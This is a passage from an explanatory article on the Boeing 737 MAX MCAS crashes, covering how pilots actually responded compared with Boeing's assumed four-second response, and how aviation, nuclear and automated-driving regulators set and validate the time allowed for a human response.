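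These alarms appear to have affected the two accident crews differently. The Lion Air 610 crew had almost two minutes of airspeed and altitude problems before MCAS began, so they already had an explanation and a checklist when the trim started to move. The Ethiopian crew never discussed the airspeed and altitude messages, and the BEA concludes that they most probably never saw them, so the messages are unlikely to have led them to the wrong checklist. They appear to have been overwhelmed, and no one answered when the captain asked "What's going on?" Almost three minutes after MCAS first moved the stabilizer, and 50 seconds before the recording ended, the pilots reviewed the Master Caution and read out "left alpha vane", another name for the sensor at fault.

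The NTSB cites research done for NASA on how competing alerts could overload a pilot, narrow attention and delay the right response. It compares the MAX accidents with the 2009 crash of Air France 447, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew work out that ice had blocked their airspeed probes.

### Why the movement did not look like a runaway

Boeing had predicted that pilots would recognise a *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer. But MCAS moved the stabilizer for no more than nine or ten seconds at a time, with pauses in between. A pilot who trimmed and saw the movement stop had some reason to think the trim was working.

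To recognise the pattern, a pilot had to connect several movements that each seemed to end normally. On the earlier flight, the captain saw his first officer's trim inputs stop the movement, but he still had to notice that it kept starting again. On Lion Air 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, or at least once every 18 seconds on average, and each time the crew had to trim again before they could consider anything else.

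A turning trim wheel was also a familiar sight and sound. In EAIB's transcript of the Ethiopian cockpit recording, the wheel's sound appears six times between lift-off and autopilot engagement, before MCAS could act. The pilots had made some of those movements themselves. MCAS was also an extension of an older system that trims the aircraft automatically in manual flight. Pilots had to notice that the wheel was turning for too long and in the wrong direction while the stick shaker rattled.

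Nine seconds is a long trim movement, and a pilot cannot easily overlook a pull of 90 pounds. Both crews knew that something was wrong. The Ethiopian captain spoke of a "flight control problem" within two seconds of the first movement, but his aircraft had already been rolling from side to side and had just lost its autopilot. The Lion Air first officer also reported a flight control problem to air traffic control, but that was 41 seconds before MCAS began. Neither remark proves that its speaker had noticed the stabilizer, so an assessor who took either as the moment of recognition would make the recognition time far too short.

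### The dispute over the crews

Ethiopia's final report gives the probable cause of the crash as repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS after a false sensor reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The American and French investigators, the NTSB and the BEA, thought this incomplete. In comments of March 2022, quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB argued that a crew could have recovered the aircraft by managing the event properly with the procedures of the time. The Ethiopian report appeared without these comments, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself, which was unusual. The BEA accepted the Ethiopian account of MCAS but added that inadequate crew actions and poor coordination had contributed, especially before MCAS first activated.

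The BEA argues that the crew should have responded to the stick shaker by switching off the autothrottle and leaving the autopilot off. Instead, the captain repeatedly tried to engage the autopilot, and the autothrottle stayed on. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying at 332 knots when the crew cut out the trim. It soon passed its limit of 340 knots and stayed above it for the rest of the flight. The extra speed increased the forces on both the column and the manual trim wheel, which is probably part of the reason the first officer could not turn the wheel.

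The pilots' failure to reduce thrust is the hardest criticism to answer by pointing to MCAS, because a pilot can reduce thrust without understanding the trim fault. The overspeed warning sounded and both pilots called out the speed, but neither reduced it. The design also contributed. EAIB found that the false reading had left the autothrottle without valid commands and that the crew received no explicit alert about this. However, the pilots could still have pulled the thrust levers back by hand.

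The Ethiopian crew also had a warning that the Lion Air crews lacked. The NTSB says Boeing had given all MAX operators information about MCAS four months before the crash. In a directive of 7 November 2018, the FAA described repeated nose-down trim after a false sensor reading and told pilots to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there. However, Aviation Week notes that the authorities required instructions for pilots but not formal training. Ethiopian Airlines distributed the material only through an electronic system, and the BEA objected that this did not let the airline check whether pilots had read and understood it.

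The FAA's earlier warning about this failure may explain why the first officer suggested the cutout switches as soon as he did. The crew still took about 38 seconds to use them. Boeing had assumed that pilots who had never heard of MCAS would respond in about four seconds.

The Indonesian investigators put more weight on the design. According to DW, they told the victims' families that the assumptions about pilot response had followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. They did not treat the design as the only cause. AVweb's *Lion Air* quotes the investigator Nurcahyo Utomo, who listed nine contributing factors and said the accident might not have happened if any one of them had been absent. In 2019 the NTSB also focused on certification, and noted that industry experts generally expect a design to limit the consequences of human error.

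That position has a weakness too. The NTSB's 2019 report, which relied on preliminary accounts, shows that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and the final timelines support this. The report does not show how much of the difference came from the alarms rather than from training, teamwork or experience. The earlier Lion Air crew managed the failure despite the stick shaker and the same disagreement messages, so the alarms alone did not make it unmanageable.

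### The crew that landed

Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator and former airline pilot, said in Fortune (2018), "I would be very interested in knowing why one crew was able to cope". The earlier flight supports Boeing to the extent that it is strong evidence that a crew could keep the aircraft under control and land it using the cutout switches and hand trimming.

This flight gives much less support to the assumption that pilots would respond quickly. The captain found the cause only after several activations, once he had handed the flying to someone else. An off-duty pilot was reportedly in the cockpit as well, which would have given the crew a third observer that a normal crew lacks. The captain confirmed his diagnosis by switching the trim back on and watching the problem return. He had time for this test because the first officer had kept trimming against MCAS and the aircraft was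 still controllable.

The crew's success also did little to help the next crew. After landing, they reported the airspeed, altitude and elevator feel problems, but KNKT found that they did not mention the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches. The aircraft also had no working alert for a disagreement between its two angle-of-attack sensors. Such an alert might have directed the mechanics to the fault. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators thought this missing information made the next crew less able to predict and prepare for the same problems.

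Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would succeed, but they are enough to cast doubt on an analysis that treats the correction as made. Suppose that 99 in 100 crews would save the aircraft. If each crew's result were independent, the chance that two or more of the three would fail is about

3 × 0.01² = 0.0003

or 3 in 10,000. The flights were not a random sample, and two of them involved the same aircraft, so this is only a rough check. A much lower success rate is still a more natural reading of the record than two exceptional crews in a row.

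A finding of crew error does not make the assumption correct either. Investigators identify error by comparing what pilots did with the procedures they should have followed, but Boeing had predicted what pilots would actually do. Mistakes by licensed crews in the situation an assessment covers are evidence against that prediction. They would be weaker evidence if the crews had been far outside the range of pilots Boeing could expect to fly the aircraft. The Ethiopian captain had 8,122 flight hours and good results in recent simulator checks. His first officer had only 361 hours, but he was qualified for the MAX, and Boeing was selling the aircraft to airlines around the world that could legally assign such a pilot as first officer.

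The BEA's criticisms of the Ethiopian crew and the NTSB's criticisms of the safety assessment can therefore both be correct. The crew might well have saved the aircraft if they had used less thrust and held the first trim input longer. MCAS need not have activated at all if it had compared the two sensors, whose readings differed by as much as 59 degrees.

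## Measuring how long people take to respond to a surprise

The three MCAS flights show that a crew can take far longer than four seconds to respond. Measuring how often crews take that long requires presenting the same failure to many pilots and recording what each of them does.

The record has to include what the pilot did as well as how soon, because a quick response can make things worse. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* (2025) gives the example of Colgan Air 3407, which crashed in New York State in 2009. The crew responded to an unexpected stall by pulling the nose up instead of lowering it, and overrode an automatic system that would have helped them. A test that timed only the first control movement would count this as a response.

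### Startle and surprise

Startle is the brief reflex to a sudden stimulus such as a bang. It usually begins within a tenth of a second and includes blinking, raised shoulders and bent elbows. If the threat continues, a stress response follows, with a faster heartbeat and narrower attention. Surprise is the slower effort to make sense of an event that contradicts expectations. Lightning in a forecast thunderstorm can startle a pilot without much surprise, and a display that silently goes black can do the reverse.

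*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) used both of these events to compare the two effects. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short flights alone in a moving simulator set up as a light twin-propeller aircraft. Six flights contained an unexpected event and two were normal. While flying, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Slower or less accurate clicking was a sign that the pilot had less attention to spare. After each flight, the pilots rated how startled and how surprised they had been, from 1 to 5.

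Each extra point of startle went with clicks that were 49 milliseconds slower. Between the lowest and highest ratings, the difference was therefore

4 × 49 = 196 milliseconds

or about a fifth of a second. Surprise had no significant effect of its own once the analysis allowed for startle, the scenario and differences between pilots. The researchers suggest that their events may not have been complex enough to make pilots rethink the situation.

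A fifth of a second is a small part of a ten-second response. The clicks measured pilots' spare attention, not how long they needed to diagnose the failure, and a real emergency would probably startle them more than a simulated one. Still, the result suggests that the reflex accounts for little of a long delay. Pilots probably spend more of that time working out what has happened, which is harder under stress.

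The pilots' task also affected their speed and accuracy. After an engine failure, which they had to counter with the column and pedals, their clicks were 257 milliseconds slower than in a normal take-off, and their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower.

One of the scenarios was close to the opening of Ethiopian 302. In it, a bird struck the angle-of-attack sensor at 800 feet and set off a false stall alarm and the stick shaker, which both kept going. The aircraft still flew normally and the pilots had nothing to correct, but their clicking slowed about as much as in the flights that demanded manual control. Their speed had not recovered by the end of the 28-second measurement, whereas the effects of the lightning and the blank display soon faded. This comparison is only descriptive, because the false alarm did not differ significantly from a normal take-off once the analysis adjusted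 for the pilots' ratings. The result is still a reason to leave the alarms running when testing how pilots respond to a second problem.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

A pilot may know a procedure well and still not see that it applies. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested this with eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. They first presented emergencies the way pilots practise them in training, and all eighteen responded correctly to each one. They then presented the same emergencies in circumstances that differed from the usual drill. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

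Because the same people faced the same emergencies, a lack of skill or procedural knowledge cannot easily explain the difference. Geven attributed it to ordinary drills, which don't give pilots practice in recognising the many forms an emergency can take. A drill in which the pilot knows which failure is coming, and when, tests the response but little of the recognition. The MCAS crews had a similar problem because they had to recognise a runaway stabilizer that kept stopping.

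The pilots' correct responses to the familiar drills were not especially quick. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that pilots took substantially longer than the FAA's one second for recognition and three seconds for reaction, even when they expected the event. Surprise therefore cannot explain all of the extra time.

The reviewers also cited three FAA studies, from 1997, 2002 and 2005, of general aviation pilots, who fly private and other non-airline aircraft. These pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond. Airline pilots have more training and usually a colleague beside them, so an assessor should not apply the same times to an airliner. But the studies are a reason not to assume that pilots will notice every failure promptly. The reviewers pointed out that automation can mask a failure, which then develops for some time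 before a pilot can notice it.

### Whether training shortens the response

Casner advised varying the drills and sometimes taking pilots by surprise. There is some evidence that this works for failures related to the ones practised. Ten airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulator, in varied and unpredictable forms, while another ten practised the same failures predictably. The first group took longer to identify the failures during practice. All twenty then faced a partly new situation that called for the same skills, and the first group understood and handled it better.

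The two groups did not differ significantly when the surprise was a faulty airspeed reading, which neither had practised. With only ten people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the evidence suggests that varied practice teaches people to recognise related failures but does not make them respond faster to surprises in general.

Experience may help too. In the study by Chen and colleagues, pilots with more flight hours slowed down less on the clicking task, with a correlation of −0.60. The correlation with age was almost the same, so the study cannot separate the effect of experience from that of age. It is also weak evidence of how quickly an experienced pilot would diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

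No training programme can include every failure. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, an FAA-funded review, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argued that advanced aircraft can get into too many states for checklists to cover them all, and recommended teaching pilots to solve problems flexibly. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* (2023) also favours training with varied, unexpected scenarios, but it leaves the effect of experience, and how threatening an event must be to cause startle, to further research.

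An assessor should therefore be wary of a claim that pilots will respond sooner because they have been trained to handle startle and surprise. The training may well be worthwhile, but to justify a shorter response time, the manufacturer would have to test trained pilots on the failure being assessed or a very similar one.

### How to run a valid test

Participants should have the same training, experience and expectations as the people who will use the system. For an airliner sold worldwide, this means line pilots from several countries, including some who are newly qualified. Test pilots may be useful for finding out whether a pilot can save the aircraft at all, but they have more practice with failures than almost anyone who will fly it.

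Participants should not know which failure is coming, or when. This is hard to arrange because a pilot who has met one surprise will look out for the next. Chen and colleagues included two uneventful flights and also ran the number task when nothing was about to happen, so that pilots could not use the task to predict an event. The order of the flights still affected the pilots' accuracy, and the researchers had explained startle and surprise in the briefing, so the pilots had some idea of what to expect. The cleanest measurement is each pilot's first response to the failure, although this requires a new pilot for every measurement.

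The simulator should produce every alert that the real failure would produce. In *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) recommended testing assumptions about the crew both in isolation and in combination with other cockpit systems. The group also said that tests should extend beyond the parts of the aircraft that a design change affects, because a new function may interact with old equipment. For example, the stick shaker was not part of the new MCAS software, so a test limited to what Boeing had changed could easily have left it out.

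The workload should also be realistic. A crew that has just taken off is talking to air traffic control, retracting the flaps and watching for other aircraft. If the failure sends the pilots to a checklist, they should have to work through it during the test. If two pilots would fly together in service, two should fly together in the test, since one may notice what the other misses or interrupt at the wrong moment.

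Testers should start the clock when the failure begins. If they start it when an alarm sounds, or when they think the pilot should have noticed, they leave out part of the recognition time. They should also decide in advance which action counts as correct, and record separately when the pilot identifies the problem, begins the correction and completes it. Identification is the hardest of these to observe. Asking pilots to call out any problem lets testers hear when they identify it, but also encourages pilots to look for one.

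GAMA wanted more testing when the crew's task is critical, the design is new or complex, or confidence in the assumption is low. Its members build aircraft and avionics and would have to pay for these tests, which makes their support more credible. However, GAMA wanted industry to write the method for validating these assumptions. It noted that, more than four years after the first crash, there was still no guidance on how to validate them in a functional hazard assessment. In the same month, May 2023, the US Department of Transportation concluded that the FAA lacked measurable data on human factors, including how pilots react when something goes wrong, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*.

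### Why the average is the wrong number

A safeguard has to work for slower people too, and an average does not show how slow they are. Response times tend to be lopsided, because nobody can respond in less than zero seconds but a few people may take very long. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape.

Suppose that the response times to some failure follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 6 seconds and a spread, called sigma, of 0.6. These numbers are invented as an illustration and are not pilot data. The share of people who take longer than *t* seconds is

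1 − Φ(ln(*t* ÷ 6) ÷ 0.6)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For 4 seconds, the value is ln(4 ÷ 6) ÷ 0.6, or about −0.68. A quarter of the curve lies below that, so 75 percent of people take longer than 4 seconds. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95 percent of people have responded, is

6 × e^(1.645 × 0.6) ≈ 16 seconds

| Time allowed for the response | Share of people who respond too late |
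|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 75% |
| 6 seconds (the median) | 50% |
| 7.2 seconds (the average) | 38% |
| 10 seconds | 20% |
| 16 seconds | 5% |
| 24 seconds | 1% |

If a designer allowed 10 seconds, one person in five would respond too late, even though the average response time is 7.2 seconds. Two systems with the same average could need quite different designs, because the average doesn't show how widely the times are spread. If sigma were 0.3 and the average were still 7.2 seconds, the 95th percentile would be about 11 seconds instead of 16.

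An average response time also can't include people who never respond. The crew of Lion Air 610 never used the cutout switches, so they had no response time for that action. If testers leave such crews out, the average improves because the worst results are missing. Chen and colleagues excluded missed clicks when they calculated reaction times, and on two flights the pilot gave too few correct answers for them to calculate one. They reported accuracy separately, so these exclusions didn't hide the failures. In a test of a safeguard, the most useful figure is the share of *all* participants who complete the correct action within the time available, counting anyone who acts wrongly or not at all as a failure.

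### An allegation about the recertification tests

A brief hint before a test can eliminate the recognition time that the test is meant to measure. Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee alleged in *Aviation Safety Oversight* (2020) that Boeing officials gave such a hint in July 2019, while the FAA was reviewing whether the MAX could fly again.

Their account, which comes from a whistleblower who had worked as an FAA safety inspector, describes a simulator test in which two FAA test pilots had to respond to a runaway stabilizer caused by MCAS. Just before the test, Boeing officials reportedly told the pilots, "remember, get right on that pickle switch", meaning the trim switches on the control wheel. One pilot responded in about 4 seconds and the other in about 16. The staff concluded that the FAA and Boeing officials involved had decided in advance to confirm the four-second assumption.

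Boeing said it took the findings seriously and would keep reviewing the report, but AIN's *Senate Report Blasts FAA and Boeing Over Max Recertification* (2020) noted that the company did not respond directly to this allegation. The FAA said the report contained "a number of unsubstantiated allegations" and called its own review of the aircraft thorough and deliberate, according to DW's *Boeing 737 Max cockpit testing criticized* (2020).

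The account of the test is corroborated but not proven. A second FAA employee confirmed the details and results in an interview, though the staff do not say whether that person was present. The staff also tried to question another employee, who they understood to be the slower pilot, but a Transportation Department lawyer would not allow an answer. They also give conflicting dates for the test. In one place they say it took place in July 2019, and in another they say it was more than a year after the second crash, which happened in March 2019.

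If the account is true, the four-second result is very weak evidence, because the pilot knew that a failure was coming and which control would counter it. The 16-second result is more informative, because the slower pilot had the same advantage and still took four times as long as Boeing assumed. That makes it hard to treat four seconds as a cautious figure. However, results from two test pilots cannot show how an airline crew would perform.

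The whistleblower also ran an informal test, encouraged by officials from the FAA group that evaluates new aircraft. Three airline crews, picked at random during simulator training on the previous 737 model, met a runaway stabilizer:

| | Fastest | Middle | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 7 s | 9 s | 11 s |
| Time to complete the correction | 49 s | 53 s | 62 s |

At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would have moved the stabilizer about 2.4 degrees in 9 seconds, almost the limit for a single activation. These crews were more representative of ordinary pilots than the test pilots were, but the failure was probably easier to recognise than the one on the accident flights, because the simulator had no MCAS. Crews also expect failures during training. The committee's staff note that many US airlines have pilots carry out this procedure from a checklist rather than from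 memory, which may have made the corrections take longer.

All three crews ended up nose-down but recovered. This is strong evidence against assuming a four-second response but weaker evidence against relying on the crew as a safeguard, because a slow response can be good enough if the design leaves time for it. The test was small and informal, and the person who ran it already doubted the assumption, so the FAA would have needed to repeat it with more crews before relying on the numbers.

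### What simulator tests cannot show

People in a simulator know they cannot die there. Chen and colleagues thought this had probably made their pilots less startled than they would have been in a real emergency. Participants also expect something to happen, because that is usually why they are there. Both effects probably make the measured times too short. But a simulator can also slow people down. Chen's pilots flew alone in a model of a light aircraft, which was not how most of them normally worked. Nobody knows how many seconds to add to the measured times, so an assessor cannot correct them that way.

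Small samples can easily miss the slow responses that matter most. Suppose that 5 percent of all pilots would fail to respond in time. The chance that a random group of eighteen includes none of them is

0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.40

so a test of this size would show a perfect result four times in ten. To claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of pilots would fail, a tester needs 59 pilots and no failures. To claim fewer than 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000. By the same arithmetic, the perfect result of the eighteen 747 pilots on familiar emergencies is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15 percent. Experiments of this size are good at showing that an assumption is wrong, since a few slow responses are enough. They are much weaker at showing that one is right.

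Even a large sample covers only the failure the testers chose. Hancock and colleagues expect unexpected events to become rarer and more individual as automation handles the common ones. Testers cannot measure responses to an event nobody has thought of. If they simplify a known failure, as Boeing did, they learn only how people respond to the simplified version.

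## Setting the time allowed for a human response

Even good data on response times don't determine how long a design must give a person to respond, or what should happen when the person needs longer. Regulators of airliners, nuclear plants and automated cars have made these choices differently.

| | Airliners in the United States | Nuclear plants in the United States | Automated lane keeping in cars |
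|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time allowed | About four seconds, taken from flight test guidance | Minutes | At least ten seconds in most cases |
| Basis for the time | Convention | Fixed minimums, or a demonstration by a plant crew plus extra time | A fixed figure in an international regulation |
| If the person is too slow | Depends on the design | The plant should have allowed more time or used another protection | The car stops itself |

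### What the NTSB asked the FAA to change

In September 2019, six months after the second crash, the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations about assumed pilot responses.

| Number | What the NTSB asked the FAA to do |
|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Make Boeing consider every alert that could affect pilots in the 737 MAX assessments that assumed immediate, correct action, and improve the design, procedures or training where needed |
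| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other large aircraft types certified in the US |
| A-19-12 | Tell foreign regulators about A-19-11 and encourage them to act on it |
| A-19-13 | Develop tools and methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to serious failures |
| A-19-14 | Write those methods into the rules and guidance, and re-examine the response assumptions that the guidance already permits |
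| A-19-15 | Develop design standards for systems that show pilots more clearly what has failed and what matters most |
| A-19-16 | Require such systems on large aircraft |

A-19-14 is the recommendation that addresses the four-second assumption, but it depends on A-19-13, because the FAA needs a validation method before it can require one. A-19-15 and A-19-16 are instead meant to shorten the recognition time, and they address a weakness the MAX inherited from older 737s. *Three Years After Lion Air 610* (2023), by staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, states that the FAA exempted the MAX from a rule requiring alerts to reach the crew through at least two senses and prohibiting inappropriate or unnecessary alerts.

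The FAA has since changed its rules on safety assessments, issuing a new rule on 27 August 2024 that took effect on 26 September. Aviation Daily's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024) reports that the rule addresses four NTSB recommendations from three accident investigations. It standardises the criteria for assessing systems, including flight controls, but standard criteria are not the validation method requested in A-19-13. According to AIN (2024), the requirement to follow the new criteria applies to applicants for type certification. The rule therefore does not, on its own, make manufacturers carry out the re-examination of in-service aircraft requested in A-19-11.

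The NTSB keeps the official status of each recommendation in CAROL, its public database. Anyone who relies on one of the seven should check its status there, because the FAA may say it has addressed a recommendation that the NTSB still considers open.

### A legal duty that depends on a review

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Section 119 says that manufacturers must account for realistic pilot response times, but the duty begins only at the end of a sequence:

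1. The FAA starts an expert review of the assumptions that it and manufacturers make about pilots. The deadline for starting was 26 January 2021.
2. The FAA reports the results to Congress within 30 days of the end of the review.
3. The FAA issues the regulations that it considers necessary to carry out the experts' recommendations.
4. From the following day, the FAA may not certify a new or amended airliner type unless the manufacturer has shown that it used realistic response times.

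The duty is demanding because the assumed times must rest on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and must take account of the scientific consensus among human factors experts. The duty covers passenger aircraft with at least 30 seats and their cargo versions. Congress also assigned the reviewers the right subjects, including failures that set off several conflicting alerts, differences in pilot training around the world, and the interaction of new technology with unchanged systems.

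This sequence is weak because the Act sets a deadline for starting the review but none for finishing it. The Act also lets the FAA decide which regulations are necessary, so the duty might never begin if the FAA decided that none were.

In October 2021, staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that the expert panel was at work and that its final report was due in 2022. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, last updated in November 2024, describes new guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path as a step towards some of the requirements in section 119, but doesn't mention a completed review. This is weak evidence, because the same page still describes the August 2024 safety assessment rule as a proposal. The FAA's *Reports to Congress*, which extends into 2026, doesn't include a report on the review among its recent entries either, though the list may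 be incomplete. Together, these records suggest that the FAA has not issued the regulations that would start the duty.

In June 2026 the FAA proposed further changes to the certification standards for large aircraft. It called the changes "deregulatory and relieving" and later extended the comment period. The three-second figure in the out-of-trim test is part of a regulation, so changing it would take a rulemaking of this kind. The FAA could revise the one-second recognition time and the three-second reaction time more easily, since they appear only in guidance.

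Other parts of the Act don't depend on the review. The FAA may no longer let a manufacturer certify a critical design feature on the agency's behalf until the FAA has validated the assumptions about people that the feature relies on. This rule took effect as soon as the Act passed. If it had applied to MCAS, and the FAA had recognised MCAS as critical, the FAA itself would have had to examine the assumed pilot response.

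Section 115 directs the FAA to write regulations for new versions of existing aircraft. Manufacturers must assess how each significant design change affects the whole aircraft, using realistic response times, and update the assessment after each later significant change. They must also give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions. The update requirement closely fits what happened in March 2016, when Boeing raised the MCAS limit without revising the written assessment. But the FAA decides which changes are significant, and Boeing had considered this one less critical than MCAS's operation in high-speed flight.

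The Act also requires manufacturers to use airline pilots with varying levels of experience in operational evaluations. In late 2021 the FAA added such pilots to the boards that help determine training requirements for a new aircraft. Their performance could reveal slow responses, but a board that meets to set training requirements may discover them too late for the manufacturer to change the design.

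### Proposals from manufacturers and Europe

The Joint Authorities Technical Review had recommended that the FAA base its recognition and reaction times on scientific studies. GAMA, the manufacturers' association, proposed a compromise in which a manufacturer could still start from a standard time but would have to validate it for the failure in question, with representative pilots in realistic conditions. If the pilots took longer, the manufacturer would have to account for the measured times in the design and the safety assessment.

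This is a reasonable use of a fixed figure, because testing every minor failure would be expensive and many leave plenty of time to respond. But much depends on who chooses the representative pilots. As GAMA noted, the guidance lets a manufacturer assume a "qualified" crew without defining one.

Airline experience could provide a further check. An official committee set up after the crashes recommended that manufacturers share the assumptions in their safety assessments with airlines and use feedback from airlines to validate them. In response, the FAA (2022) promised to evaluate the existing rules and standards on how people interact with aircraft systems. Airline feedback might have been valuable in October 2018, when a Lion Air crew needed several MCAS activations to find the cause. But the crew did not report using the cutout switches, and Boeing had not shared its assumption about how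 pilots would respond, so the airline could not have compared the crew's response with it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed the problem in a certification memorandum, CM-SA-002, on human factors in functional hazard assessments. GAMA says that EASA first issued the memorandum in 2022 and that it has a part on flight crew response. Such memoranda are guidance and do not create new requirements. In November 2022, EASA also proposed changes to its rule and guidance on designing cockpits around the crew's abilities.

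The FAA drafted its revised guidance on system safety to match EASA's more closely. In the 2024 edition, the FAA asks manufacturers to verify that the crew can act in time, but leaves them to work out how many seconds that means and how to prove it.

### How nuclear plants build a time margin

The US nuclear industry has a standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, for deciding whether a safety action can be left to an operator. It sets the minimum times that designers must allow for operators to diagnose an event and act on it. These times are in minutes, and they are much longer for work outside the control room. If the action must happen sooner, the designers should automate it.

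The FAA's one-second recognition time is also a kind of minimum, but it is so short that it rules out almost no designs. The nuclear minimums are long enough to affect the design, and they apply before anyone has watched a crew perform the action.

NUREG-1852, the NRC's 2007 guidance on manual actions after a fire, instead assesses each task individually. The plant calculates the time available from the expected course of the fire and the behaviour of the reactor. An established crew then carries out the action with the procedures, equipment, staffing and communications it would have in a real fire. The action is feasible if the crew finishes in time, but to be considered reliable it also needs enough extra time to cover whatever the demonstration left out.

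The following figures are invented to show the method. A fire damages the cable to a valve, and the reactor needs the valve open within 45 minutes of the start of the fire. In the demonstration, the crew takes 8 minutes to recognise the problem and 2 more to send an operator. The operator takes 14 minutes to reach the valve, open it and confirm that water is flowing. The time margin is

45 − (8 + 2 + 14) = 21 minutes

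The plant then estimates how much time the missing conditions could add:

| Condition missing from the demonstration | Extra time |
|---|---|
| A slower crew | 5 minutes |
| Smoke on the route | 4 minutes |
| A locked door or stiff handwheel | 3 minutes |
| Going to the wrong valve first, then correcting the mistake | 6 minutes |
| Total | 18 minutes |

The 21-minute margin covers the 18 minutes of possible delays with 3 minutes to spare, so the action passes. But the 45 minutes available is an estimate. If a less favourable calculation gives 38 minutes, the margin falls to 14 minutes, which is too short to cover the delays. The action is still feasible, because the crew finished in 24 minutes, but the plant has not shown that the action is reliable. The plant could shorten the task by installing a clearer alarm or moving the valve's controls, or it could protect the cable from fire so that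 nobody needs to reach the valve.

Adding up every delay is cautious, because a crew is unlikely to meet all of them in the same fire. Some delays may make others worse, however, as when an operator who cannot see through smoke goes to the wrong valve. The total also depends on judgement, but a reviewer can dispute each entry and see whether any are missing, which is not possible with a single assumed figure.

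Boeing had enough information to try the same calculation. If the time available was the ten-second limit in its coordination sheets, the margin for a typical four-second response was

10 − 4 = 6 seconds

Those six seconds had to allow for slower pilots, surprise, the stick shaker and the airspeed warnings. One of the two test pilots in 2012 had already used all six seconds without the extra alarms. The comparison is rough, because the sheets concerned a steep turn and not the conditions of the accident flights, but it would have shown Boeing that a typical response time did not justify relying on the crew.

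The nuclear method has the same limits as other small tests, since the plant may rely on a single crew that knows it is being tested. But a plant can train and test the small group of people who will perform the action, which an aircraft manufacturer like Boeing could not do with all the airline pilots who would fly the MAX.

### Ten seconds' warning in an automated car

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. When the system can no longer continue, it issues a transition demand, a signal for the driver to take over. It must make the signal more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it slows down gently and stops. The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand began before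 starting this manoeuvre.

The first version of the regulation, from 2020, limited these systems to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. At the higher speed, the car travels much farther in the same ten seconds. The table assumes that the car keeps a steady speed during the warning and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for the manoeuvre.

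| Speed | Distance during the warning | Distance while stopping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before it reaches a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway. Some events cannot be foreseen half a kilometre ahead, so the car must brake or swerve by itself to avoid an imminent collision, and it may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre at once after a severe fault. The ten seconds apply only where the automation can keep the car safe in the meantime.

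Measured takeover times suggest that ten seconds is enough for most drivers but not for all. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or other device. Many of the experiments used urgent situations, so the average might be misleading for a calm motorway journey.

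In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, sometimes while they were reading a newspaper. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and were slower and more variable when they had been reading. A ten-second warning would therefore sometimes run out before the driver took control. Some of the long times probably reflect drivers who saw no reason to hurry, so the results do not show that a driver would need 26 seconds in an emergency.

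If the driver doesn't respond within ten seconds, the car stops, so the regulation doesn't depend on every driver responding in that time. It also requires the system to keep checking that the driver is in the seat, belted and alert enough to take over. Boeing had no equivalent fallback for a crew that took longer than four seconds to respond, and MCAS continued to move the stabilizer.

Stopping has dangers too, especially in a live traffic lane. A quick response can also be a bad one. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds has met the demand and switched off the automation, but may not yet have noticed the lorry in the next lane. The important time for such drivers is how long they need to understand the traffic, which a takeover time measured at the steering wheel doesn't include.

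### Needing the pilot less

After the crashes, Boeing changed the MCAS software so that much less depended on how quickly the pilot responded, rather than keeping it unchanged and trying to justify a longer response time. The FAA (2020) set the aim that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system must not depend on how promptly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS | What this changes for the pilot |
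|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Acted on one angle-of-attack sensor | Compares both | A single false reading no longer creates the emergency |
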